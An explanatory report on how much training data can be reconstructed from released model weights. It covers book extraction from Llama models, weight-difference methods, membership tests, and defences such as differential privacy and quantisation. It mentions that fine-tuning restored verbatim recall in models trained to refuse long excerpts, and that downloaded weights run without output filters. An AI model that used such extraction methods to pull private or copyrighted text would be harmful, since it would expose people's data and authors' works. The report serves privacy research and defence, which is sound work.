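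The census team could confirm from public data that a reconstruction was unique wherever solution variability was zero. That check worked because the unknowns were whole numbers, the equations were linear and exact, and the tables gave the number of people on every block. The equations for a neural network are not linear in the pixels, so gradient descent can find a solution but can't rule out others. They also hold only approximately after a finite training run, and the attacker may not know how many training records there are. Refael and colleagues have shown that other solutions exist for a ReLU network when the attacker has no prior on the training data.

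Shen and colleagues' theorem comes closest to certifying that a network's weights fix its training set uniquely. Its condition on network width depends only on the weights, so an attacker could check it. But the attacker would have to assume that the records are independent and of equal length, and that training reached the exact solution.

A very accurate membership test could also check individual reconstructions. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves that an attacker can use such a test to produce a reconstruction that, with high probability, contains only real training records. In this theorem, the attacker designs the population the records come from and knows its details. For $n$ records and a failure probability of about $\delta$, the test's false-positive rate must be on the order of $\delta^2/n^2$. With 500 records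 and a $\delta$ of 1 percent, that is one false positive in 2.5 billion, ignoring constants. Wen and colleagues note that no existing membership test is perfectly accurate.

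## What has been recovered from released language models

The three views also lead to different predictions about language models. If exact weights worked like exact answers, an attacker could recover most of the training text. If limited capacity protected every text equally, an attacker would recover almost nothing from a model trained on far more text than it can store. The third view predicts that an attacker will recover a small share of the text, including a few complete works. Researchers can test these predictions because companies have released the weights of many language models and some of their training texts are known.

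### Passages and whole books

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model can sometimes reproduce passages it memorised in training. Most later studies gave a model the beginning of a training passage, let it continue with the most probable token at each step, and checked whether the result matched the original. Cooper and colleagues instead computed how likely a model is to produce the passage.

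Suppose a passage in a book continues with the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_{50}$ after a prompt taken from the same page. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so its probability of generating exactly these 50 is a product:

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{50} \Pr(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Anyone with the weights and the book can compute all 50 factors by running the model once over the true text, without generating anything. Someone who gave the model the same prompt repeatedly would get the exact passage about once in every $1/p$ attempts.

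A product of 50 probabilities is usually tiny. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 90 percent, $p$ would be only 0.5 percent. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token. For Meta's Llama 1 30B and a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, $p$ was 35 percent, or about one attempt in three.

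The researchers repeated the calculation for overlapping passages throughout each book. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted passage. The 200 books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. The researchers drew 100 of them at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including well-known titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. The sample therefore has a larger share of famous books than the collection does.

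Llama 3.1 70B, the model that memorised the most, had memorised only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from all of Books3. But it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. The next table shows how much coverage can vary, using *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta. Each column gives the percentage of the book covered by passages whose probability is at least the stated level. All three models trained on Books3.

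| Book and model | 1 percent | 10 percent | 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 | 75.4 | 43.3 |
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 65B | 25.5 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| *Harry Potter*, Pythia 12B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Most of the 200 books, like *Sandman Slim*, showed little memorisation. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, most had coverage below 2 percent at the 0.1 percent threshold, though many exceeded 10 percent. Larger models generally memorised more than smaller ones, and among Llama models of similar size, newer versions typically memorised more than older ones. Memorisation also varied between developers. Llama 3.1 70B had 49 percent coverage of *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly drawn books, while DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about the same size, had 4 and 6 percent.

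Coverage also depends on prompt length. With the standard prompts, Cooper and colleagues found about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B. When they gave the model more of the preceding text, coverage rose to nearly 80 percent. Other books levelled off much lower, and some passages could not be recovered however long the prompt was. Every such figure is a minimum for the method that produced it.

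An attacker who needs a fresh prompt from the book for every passage must already have about half of it, so high coverage doesn't mean that the whole book can be extracted in one piece. The nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter* is the exception, because after the opening words the model was continuing its own output. Its word-by-word similarity to the original was 0.992, where 1 would be a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers describe this as an extreme case that is not representative of most other books they tested.

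This variation affects claims under US copyright law. Cooper and colleagues argue that Llama 3.1 70B may count as a derivative work of *Harry Potter*, but that the same argument fails for most books. Authors who bring a class action have to show that their claims share legal and factual issues, which is difficult if a model has memorised one author's book and hardly any of another's.

### Ruling out lucky guesses

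A model that writes fluent English might produce the next two sentences of a book without having memorised them. Cooper and colleagues tested for this by repeating their measurement on books the model could not have memorised.

Meta stopped collecting data for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the researchers chose four books published in 2025. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the only passages that passed the threshold for extraction were the copyright notice and some popular quotations. Among the roughly 62,000 other passages, the most probable had a probability of about 1 in 10 quadrillion, some ten trillion times below the threshold.

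They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books. The method recovered text from four small areas of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Both appear all over the internet, so Phi 4 had very probably memorised them from other sources.

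These controls are strong evidence that a passage above the threshold is memorised. They also show that the model could have learned it from a source other than the book. To determine whether a company trained on a particular novel, a court would need to look at passages that appear only in that novel.

The controls don't help someone who doesn't have the book. That reader would see many different continuations of a prompt with nothing to show which one is from the book, though they can sometimes confirm a passage by finding it elsewhere.

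### Near copies and later models

Exact matching also misses passages that a model reproduces with a word or a comma changed. Llama 1 13B generates the exact text of one passage from *The Great Gatsby* 14 percent of the time. It generates a slightly altered version more often than that, and counting this version and a second altered one brings the total to at least 36 percent.

Adding up the probabilities of every near copy directly is impossible because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a passage of 50. Estimating the total by generating text and counting the near copies can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues reduced the work to the equivalent of about 20 attempts. Their program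 follows only the most probable continuations, then adds up the probabilities of those that end close to the original. The true probability is at least as high as this total, which leaves out any near copies the search missed.

For the open-weight model OLMo 2 32B, counting near copies as well as exact matches raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42 to 2.57 percent, so exact matching had missed nearly half of them. Some passages went from no measurable risk to a probability of extraction above 85 percent. More than 97 percent of the passages remained below the threshold for extractability by either measure.

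Two other papers report that newer models also contain whole passages or books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning restored verbatim recall of copyrighted books in models, including the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, that refuse direct requests for long excerpts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting four whole books nearly word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose weights are not public.

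The DeepSeek result is especially relevant to released weights because anyone who downloads them can train the model further. Training a model to decline to quote a book changes what it usually outputs but does not necessarily remove the book from the weights. A test that only prompts a released model for the text can therefore give false reassurance. These studies cover only models from 2025 or earlier, so they provide no recovery rates for the strongest models of late 2026.

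### Substitutes for fine-tuning data

A passage test requires already having the passage, so an attacker who wants to learn what an unknown training set contained has to start from the weights. The most promising target is the data used in post-training, the later stage in which a developer fine-tunes a base model to follow instructions or solve problems. These datasets are often small enough to fit within a model's capacity. Companies also often release the models from before and after post-training but not the data, as with Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1.

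In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) use the difference between the base model's weights, $\theta_0$, and the fine-tuned model's weights, $\theta_f$. This difference, $\theta_f - \theta_0$, is the total change that the secret data made to the weights. An attacker could try to construct a dataset that would produce the same change, as attacks on image classifiers do by adjusting pixels a little at a time. Text consists of separate tokens, which can't be adjusted gradually, so the method, called SELECT, chooses from existing texts instead.

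The attacker begins with a large pool of public text. For a classifier, the fine-tuned model first labels each text, so that a passage about a football club might get the label "sports". The attacker then calculates how training on each text would push the base model's weights, and looks for a set $B$ whose combined push

$$-\sum_{x \in B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_0; x)$$

points in the same direction as $\theta_f - \theta_0$. To imitate later stages of training, the attacker repeats the calculation at blends of the two models. Using only the last layer's gradients, in compressed form, makes this feasible for millions of documents.

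The selected texts must together reproduce the change in the weights. Suppose fine-tuning moved two weights by 3 each. One public text would push them by (2.2, 1), another is almost a copy of it, and a third would push them by (1, 2). Scored separately, the two near-copies rank highest, but together they push by about (4.4, 2), which is far from (3, 3). The first and third texts together push by (3.2, 3), which is much closer. SELECT chooses texts one at a time and tracks their combined push, which helps it avoid such duplicates.

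To test the method, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) on 10,000 examples from each of several datasets. They then selected 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which were training examples. They trained a new model on the selected passages and measured its accuracy on the original task.

| Task | Random texts | Selected texts | True data |
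|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia (14 kinds of article) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The fine-tuned model labeled the random texts too, and on AG News those labels alone were enough to reach about 65 percent accuracy. Choosing texts by their gradients raised accuracy to 80 percent, compared with 88 percent for the true data. Choosing the texts that matched best individually gave only 48 percent, because they were too similar to one another. Results on DBPedia and IMDB were much further from those for the true data. Part of the remaining gap may come from sample size, since the original models trained on ten times as many examples.

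These results concern substitutes for the training data. A news classifier trained on the selected Wikipedia passages performed well, but none of the passages was a news article from the original dataset, and they resembled the originals only slightly more than random passages did. Morris and colleagues measured the distance in meaning from the original texts as 1.07 for the selected passages and 1.11 for random ones. In a separate check, replacing every selected text with a real training example reduced the distance to 0.685.

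The substitutes also depend on what the pool contains. In one comparison, a pool of Wikipedia passages gave 79 percent accuracy on AG News, while a pool of film reviews gave 36 percent. When the researchers mixed some true training examples into the pool, the selected set came closer to the original data. An attacker might therefore find training texts that the developer took from a public source, but the method can't return a private document that isn't in the pool.

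Morris and colleagues also tried the method on Llama 3.2 models fine-tuned to continue web documents. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better. For the 3-billion-parameter model, selection reduced perplexity from 3.31 to 2.30, compared with 2.01 for the true data. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it fell from 4.15 to 2.61, but a much simpler rule based on perplexity alone reached 2.63, so this result gives little evidence that the weight difference added useful information.

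SELECT treats a change in weights as a sum of contributions from records, as does the view that exact weights are exact answers. It also shows a practical limit of this idea, because many different sets of texts push the weights in nearly the same direction. An attacker who finds one of these sets has a useful dataset without knowing what was in the original.

### The proportions in a training mixture

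WARP, which estimates only the training recipe, also needs the base and fine-tuned weights. Huang and colleagues tested it on four text datasets, treating each class, such as a news topic, as a category. For each dataset, they created 40 training sets of 5,000 examples with different known proportions of the categories, and fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on each set.

The attacker needs 2,500 labelled examples from the same source as the training data. The method scores these examples with 15 blends of the two models and averages the scores within each category. A fixed formula can convert these averages into proportions. A small neural network does so more accurately, but the attacker must first train it on models with known mixtures, 32 at a time in these tests.

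With this network, WARP's average error was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2. If the true share of sports articles were 30 percent, an error of 0.046 would mean an estimate of about 25 or 35 percent.

Errors on individual datasets varied widely around these averages. For BERT on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the error was about 0.02. For GPT-2 on a Yahoo dataset with ten topics, it was 0.064, barely better than the 0.069 from guessing equal shares. The method worked about equally well whether the developer had stopped training early or continued well past the usual point. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the method would work on large models trained in several stages with different aims.

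### Language models that read weights

In autumn 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT printed the weights of small networks as text and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra what the networks had learned. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises their results and repeats the tests with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on newly trained networks.

One test used three small language models that predict text one character at a time, trained respectively on Python code, Japanese written in Roman letters, and English Wikipedia. The file provided for each test contained only the middle layers, about 7 million weights, so it did not show which character was which. Astra named the right kind of text in all six attempts that Takehi and colleagues reported. In Kundu's 15 attempts, Claude answered "English" every time, which was correct for only one of the three models.

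Claude did much better at finding structure. Such models often contain a copying head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and predicts the character that followed it. Kundu identified these heads by running the complete models. Claude, which could not run them, multiplied tables of weights together and looked for the pattern that copying requires. Its list included the right head in all 15 attempts, though for the Python and English models it usually included others as well.

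The answers about training data followed the same pattern in other tests:

- Kundu trained three small image generators to draw circles, squares or triangles. In 11 of 21 attempts, Claude answered that the network drew handwritten digits, a very common training set for small image models.
- Other networks had learned simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole. Kundu added unused inputs and outputs so that the network's dimensions would not give the task away. In 47 of 56 attempts, Claude named a well-known task that happened to have the new dimensions.
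- Claude named three of four Atari games correctly, in 14 of 20 attempts. It found which bytes of the console's memory had the most influence on the network, then often relied on remembered lists of what those bytes mean in particular games. It never recognised *Ms. Pac-Man*, for which it had no list that fitted.

In each case, Claude based much or all of its answer on what it expected before it looked at the weights. Sometimes it found better evidence and explained it away. For example, its own analysis suggested that the Python model used far more distinct characters than the others, as computer code does, but it still answered "English". Claude did not name a task for every file, however, and correctly identified all ten untrained networks that Kundu included as controls.

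The two studies disagree about whether a language model can tell from a network's weights what kind of data it was trained on. They used different language models as readers and mostly different networks, so Kundu's result doesn't show that Astra was guessing. However, Kundu wrote the grading rules in advance and made repeated attempts, whereas Takehi and colleagues reported one to four attempts for most tests and no controls. Controls matter because a reader that always answers "English" will appear perfect if the only model tested was trained on English.

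Claude did better than Astra in one comparison. Kundu fine-tuned pairs of 270-million-parameter models, one to answer correctly and one to agree with whatever the user suggested. Claude picked the agreeable model from the weights alone in all six attempts, while Astra had failed all four attempts on a similar test. Kundu used only three pairs and gave Claude the model's vocabulary, which may have made the task easier.

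Even the successful answers described only a network's behaviour or the general type of its data. Neither study tested whether individual training records could be recovered. The strongest finding, that a language model can locate a copying head, shows that weights contain readable information about how a network works, but it is not evidence that the network's training sentences can be read in the same way.

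### Membership tests

Membership inference remains difficult on language models trained on large datasets, as the results of Hayes and colleagues and of Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues show.

Small fine-tuning datasets can leave a clearer trace. As a comparison for WARP, Huang and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning had improved the model's predictions on each example. They counted examples whose improvement exceeded a cut-off as members, then used the counts to estimate each category's share of the training data. For BERT, the average error was 0.063, slightly higher than WARP's, though the membership method was more accurate on two of the four datasets. For GPT-2, its error was 0.141, only a little better than guessing equal shares. These errors are for whole categories, so they don't show how often the test was right about an individual example. Huang and colleagues also used the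 cut-off that gave the best detection, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

Extraction can serve as a very conservative membership test. The developers of DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 did not disclose whether they had used Books3. Cooper and colleagues concluded that these models had very likely trained on at least parts of some of the same books, because the models assigned such high probabilities to distinctive passages. The controls suggest that the test produces very few false positives. But it can't show that a text was absent from the training data. Llama 3.1 70B trained on Books3, and the test still missed more than 99 percent of randomly chosen passages.

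### What each attack needed

Every successful attack combined the weights with other information. The table lists what each one recovered and what the attacker had to know beforehand.

| Recovered | Release | Prior knowledge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nearly exact copy of one book | Weights of Llama 3.1 70B | The book's opening words, and a copy to check the result | Cooper and colleagues, 2025 |
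| About 0.6 percent of random Books3 passages, but almost all of a few books | Weights of Llama 3.1 70B | The text before each passage, and the passage itself | Cooper and colleagues, 2025 |
| 2.57 percent of Wikipedia passages, exactly or nearly | Weights of OLMo 2 32B | The text before each passage, and the passage itself | Cooper and colleagues, 2026 |
| Public texts that can replace the fine-tuning data, but not the original records | Base and fine-tuned weights of GPT-2 medium and Llama 3.2 | A pool of suitable public text, and details of the training method | Morris and colleagues |
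| Each category's share of the data, with average errors of 0.046 and 0.104 | Base and fine-tuned weights of BERT and GPT-2 | The categories, labelled examples, and models trained on known mixtures | Huang and colleagues |
| Copying heads, but not the kind of training text | Middle layers of three small language models | The network's design, and general knowledge of how such networks work | Kundu |
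| Weak evidence of whether a text was in the training data | Language models trained for the study | The complete text | Hayes and colleagues |

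## Whether noise in training prevents reconstruction

Researchers extracted passages and books from Llama and other open-weight models whose developers had released exact weights, with no noise added for privacy. If weights can be inverted because they are exact, noise in training should prevent reconstruction, as the Census Bureau's noise was meant to do for the 2020 tables. But noise matters mainly for the minority of records that leak if a model's limited capacity already protects the rest.

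### Why ordinary randomness is not enough

The random starting weights and shuffled records of ordinary training don't provide differential privacy, because nothing ensures that they hide any one record's effect on the final weights. In the clinic's regression, software that reaches the minimum ends at 0.7826 and −0.0087 regardless of the starting weights or the order of the patients, so an attacker can recover all four bits as before.

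In neural networks, the randomness does affect the result. Balle and colleagues' attack failed without the starting weights, but hiding the order of the batches had a less consistent effect. When they trained digit classifiers with a small step size, different orders led to similar weights, which made the attack easier. With a larger step size, the weights varied more and reconstruction was harder.

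A developer can't rely on these obstacles, because an attacker may find out the seed or the starting weights. Attackers who extract text by prompting don't need either. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, then prompted the models with the text that preceded each one. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 94.7 percent of those it had been trained on 20 times, averaged over three training runs with different seeds.

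### Clipping and noise

The standard method of private training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It follows the recipe that Desfontaines describes for published statistics, which is to limit what each person can contribute and then add noise. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, set out the procedure. At every step, the training program does the following:

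1. It forms a batch $B$ by including each record with probability $q$, independently of the others.
2. It computes each record's gradient separately and shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$. If $C$ is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds a separate random number to each coordinate of the sum. These numbers come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma C$.
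4. It moves the weights a small step against the noisy sum.

In symbols, the noisy sum is

$$g = \sum_{z \in B} \mathrm{clip}_C\big(\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; z)\big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

Clipping limits the norm of each record's gradient to $C$, so adding or removing one record changes the sum of the gradients by at most $C$. Without that limit, an unusual record could have a gradient so large that no fixed amount of noise would hide it. The noise is proportional to $C$, so changing $C$ alone doesn't change $\varepsilon$, but *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) warns that a small $C$ may lead to underfitting.

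Every noisy sum can reveal a little about a record, so the developer has to account for the total over all $T$ steps. Roughly,

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{q\sqrt{T \log(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

Four times as many steps therefore doubles $\varepsilon$, and doubling the noise halves it. In practice, developers use software that computes a tighter figure.

Random batches help once there is noise. Google trained its VaultGemma model with $\sigma = 0.61$, so a single text sequence could shift the sum by more than one standard deviation of the noise in that direction. The noise in one step would only partly hide the sequence from someone who knew it was in the batch. But with 13 trillion tokens of training data, each sequence appeared in only about 4 of the 100,000 batches, and an attacker doesn't know which ones.

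The guarantee covers all the noisy sums together, and therefore also the final weights computed from them. The developer can publish those weights to any number of decimals without weakening the guarantee, because the protection depends on whether the computation included enough noise.

Clipping alone gives no privacy guarantee. When Noor and colleagues clipped gradients without adding noise, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 38.7 percent of the secrets that appeared 20 times in its training data and all of those that appeared 50 times. For Gemma 3 1B, clipping raised the share extracted after 50 repetitions from 61.7 to 83.3 percent. When they also added noise, with $\varepsilon = 5$, they extracted none of the 800 secrets from any of four models in any of three runs. However, their attacker could only prompt the models, not inspect the weights.

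### How guessable the record was

It takes less noise to prevent reconstruction than to prevent membership inference, because the attacker has more to find out. Balle and colleagues turned this into a bound. Let $\kappa$ be the probability that an attacker's best guess about a record is right before seeing the model. If training satisfies differential privacy with $\delta = 0$, then

$$\Pr[\text{successful reconstruction}] \le \kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}$$

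even for an informed adversary, who knows every other record. The reasoning is short. If the developer had trained without the record, the weights would contain nothing about it and the attacker would succeed with probability at most $\kappa$. Including the record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

Suppose a training photograph shows a car, and the attacker knows everything except the four digits on its licence plate. If all 10,000 combinations are equally likely, $\kappa$ is 0.0001. With $\varepsilon = 4$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 54.6, so the attacker finds the right digits with probability at most 0.55 percent. The same guarantee gives almost no protection against membership inference, because an attacker who starts with even odds on whether a record was in the data could be right with probability up to $e^4/(1+e^4)$, about 98.2 percent.

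The next table gives these upper limits for other values of $\varepsilon$ and for a random eight-digit code.

| $\varepsilon$ | Membership | Four-digit plate | Eight-digit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.027% | 0.0000027% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.55% | 0.000055% |
| 10 | 99.995% | No limit | 0.022% |

With $\varepsilon = 10$, the guarantee allows near-certain membership inference. It still protects the eight-digit code but no longer protects the plate, because four digits are too easy to guess.

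Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, extend the bound to attackers who prompt a language model as often as they like and then submit a list of $m$ guesses. They express the condition in bits. If the most likely value of a secret has probability $2^{-H}$, the attacker's chance of success stays below a risk level $\tau$ of up to one half whenever

$$H \ge \varepsilon \log_2 e + \log_2(m/\tau)$$

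At $\varepsilon = 4$, a secret needs 12.4 bits to keep an attacker's chance of guessing it in one try to 1 percent. The licence plate has 13.3 bits, which is enough for one guess but not for ten, which would require 15.7 bits. When $\delta$ is above zero, the upper limit on the attacker's probability of success rises by $\delta$.

The bound depends on a realistic estimate of what the attacker already knows. An attacker who has narrowed the record to ten candidates has a $\kappa$ of 0.1, and for $\varepsilon = 4$ the formula gives a number above 1, so it sets no limit. Hayes and colleagues found a much tighter bound by calculating it directly from the sampling rate, the noise and the number of steps. With ten candidates, 100 steps and $\varepsilon = 4$, the attacker's chance of reconstructing the record was at most about 20 percent when each batch contained 1 percent of the records, and about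 35 percent when it contained 99 percent. Two models with the same $\varepsilon$ can therefore differ considerably in how well they resist reconstruction.

Hayes and colleagues also built an attack that came close to these limits, succeeding about 15 and 32 percent of the time. The attacker sees every noisy gradient sum, subtracts the gradients of the known records, and picks the candidate whose gradient best matches the remainder. Someone who has only the final weights has less information.

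Attackers without a list of candidates did far worse. Even with all the noisy sums, they didn't begin to reconstruct handwritten digits well until $\varepsilon$ was between 100 and 1,000, or small colour photographs until it was between 1,000 and 10,000. Balle and colleagues attacked privately trained digit classifiers using only their weights. At strong privacy settings, their attack produced realistic digits that looked nothing like the missing ones.

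A developer can also start from an acceptable risk and calculate how much noise to add. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) gives a procedure for this that counts every training run on the protected records, so a developer who tries ten settings on those records and releases only the best model has to account for all ten runs.

### What private training costs

Image classifiers can tolerate this noise fairly well if most of the network has already been trained on public data. Hayes and colleagues privately trained only the last layer of such a network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Its accuracy was 61.9 percent with $\varepsilon = 1$, 89.1 percent with $\varepsilon = 10$ and 91.3 percent with $\varepsilon = 100$, compared with 93.9 percent without privacy.

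Training an entire language model with differential privacy takes much more computation. According to Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, VaultGemma was the largest open language model trained this way from the start when Google released it in September 2025. The model has one billion parameters, and its training guarantees an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Large batches reduce the damage from noise, because the gradients add up while the noise stays the same size. Google used about 518,000 sequences (about 530 million tokens) per step and trained on 2,048 chips.

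The scores below, in percent, come from the technical report, *VaultGemma*.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E (science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. The noise probably explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 design and training data. The largest loss is in factual knowledge, which often depends on a few documents.

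To test for memorisation, Google gave VaultGemma 50-token passages from about a million training samples and compared its continuations with the next 50 tokens. None matched, even allowing for differences of up to 10 percent. Every ordinary Gemma model showed detectable memorisation. This test can miss a passage that a model would produce only once in many attempts, but VaultGemma's formal privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the test.

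Private training can also make a model's output less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on recent Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. For topics in AI, an automated check found 37.7 percent of its claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 percent with $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6 percent with $\varepsilon = 8$. The original model scored 32.9 percent, so fine-tuning with $\varepsilon = 8$ had taught it little or nothing about these topics. Ramesh and colleagues found that noise spreads a model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones, and that a privately trained model learns a fact only if it recurs several times in the training data.

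In fine-tuning, the amount of accuracy lost to noise varies widely between models. Noor and colleagues tested their models on choosing which of three relations holds between two sentences. With $\varepsilon = 5$, accuracy fell from 86.5 to 73.8 percent for Gemma 2 2B and from 78.8 to 47.4 percent for Llama 3.2 1B. VaultGemma fell from 54.1 to 32.4 percent, no better than guessing. They also tried $\varepsilon = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 8$ and again extracted nothing. Together with the reconstruction bounds, these results suggest that a developer who worries only about extraction could use less noise and keep more accuracy.

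*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measured how often models repeated people's names and found that no method, including differential privacy, eliminated leakage. Differential privacy gave the strongest protection for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model but worked less well for a larger one. Names are easier to guess than phone numbers, so the bounds also guarantee less protection for them.

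Google's more recent work includes tools for private fine-tuning. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) presents a workflow for companies that want to fine-tune Gemma models on their own data. Private training at either stage, pretraining or fine-tuning, protects only the data used in that stage. After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma, which was pretrained privately, reproduced 45.8 percent of the secrets that Noor and colleagues had repeated 50 times.

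### One sequence is not one person

Differential privacy protects whatever the developer counts as one record. For VaultGemma, that is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a novel of 100,000 tokens counts as about 98 records. Google also included some documents in the training data up to seven times, though documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times. Each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee.

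If a secret appears in $k$ training sequences, the general bound on an attacker's chance of recovering it rises from $\kappa e^{\varepsilon}$ to $\kappa e^{k\varepsilon}$. For a random eight-digit code and an $\varepsilon$ of 2, the bound is below one in ten million if the code appears in one sequence and 1.2 percent if it appears in seven. With ten sequences, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the attacker's chance. Noise can still prevent extraction when the bound gives no useful guarantee, as it did when Noor and colleagues tested secrets repeated 50 times.

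Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, says that a fact appearing in only one sequence has essentially no effect on the model's answers, but that the model can generally provide a fact that appears in many. A useful model has to learn repeated facts, but training treats a widely repeated home address the same as a widely repeated fact about chemistry. The guarantee is also weakest for famous books, because their passages appear on many websites, and these books were among the most extractable works in ordinary models.

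User-level privacy would solve this for people. The developer treats everything from one person as a single record and limits its combined effect on each training step. A company can do this with its customers' messages because it knows who wrote each one. Google recommends this approach where data can be linked to individuals, but web pages rarely come with a list of everyone they mention.

### Storing weights at lower precision

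Developers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. As a privacy measure, this has the same weakness as rounding a table, because standard rounding follows a fixed rule that an attacker can imitate. This is why an attacker could still recover every patient's bit in the clinic example from weights rounded to one decimal place.

Quantisation limits how much a model can store. At 4 bits per weight, the limit is slightly above the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured as the capacity of ordinary models. At 2 bits it is well below that, so a model already at capacity would lose some of what it had memorised.

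Measurements so far show that quantisation has a real but unreliable benefit. *Bits for Privacy* (Zhang, 2025) tested CIFAR-10 classifiers at 4, 2 and 1.58 bits per weight (the last allows only three values). Lower precision made the models up to ten times less vulnerable to membership inference, but also less accurate. For language models, *Bits and Memories* (2026) found that quantisation reduced verbatim extraction faster than it harmed general prediction, at every model size and precision tested. But the paper predicts that memorised text will remain extractable from the much larger models that companies deploy, and recommends that developers not rely on quantisation to remove it.

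*An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models* (Aubinais, Formont and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate how secure a quantisation method is. Its theory describes what happens as datasets become very large, so unlike differential privacy, it doesn't give a guarantee for each record. Any benefit from quantisation also disappears if the developer publishes the full-precision weights.

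### Deduplication and output filters

Removing duplicates can prevent much of the leakage caused by repetition. Noor and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B without noise on the same 50 secrets, varying how often they appeared. They extracted none of the secrets that appeared once, 36 percent of those that appeared five times and 90 percent of those that appeared ten times. Deduplication also strengthens private training, because the privacy guarantee for a record weakens with each extra copy. But a program that removes identical texts will keep ten different letters that mention the same phone number.

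An output filter blocks memorised passages after the model has generated them. This masks memorisation without removing it, as Che and colleagues point out. A company can run such a filter on its own servers, but the filter is separate from the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.
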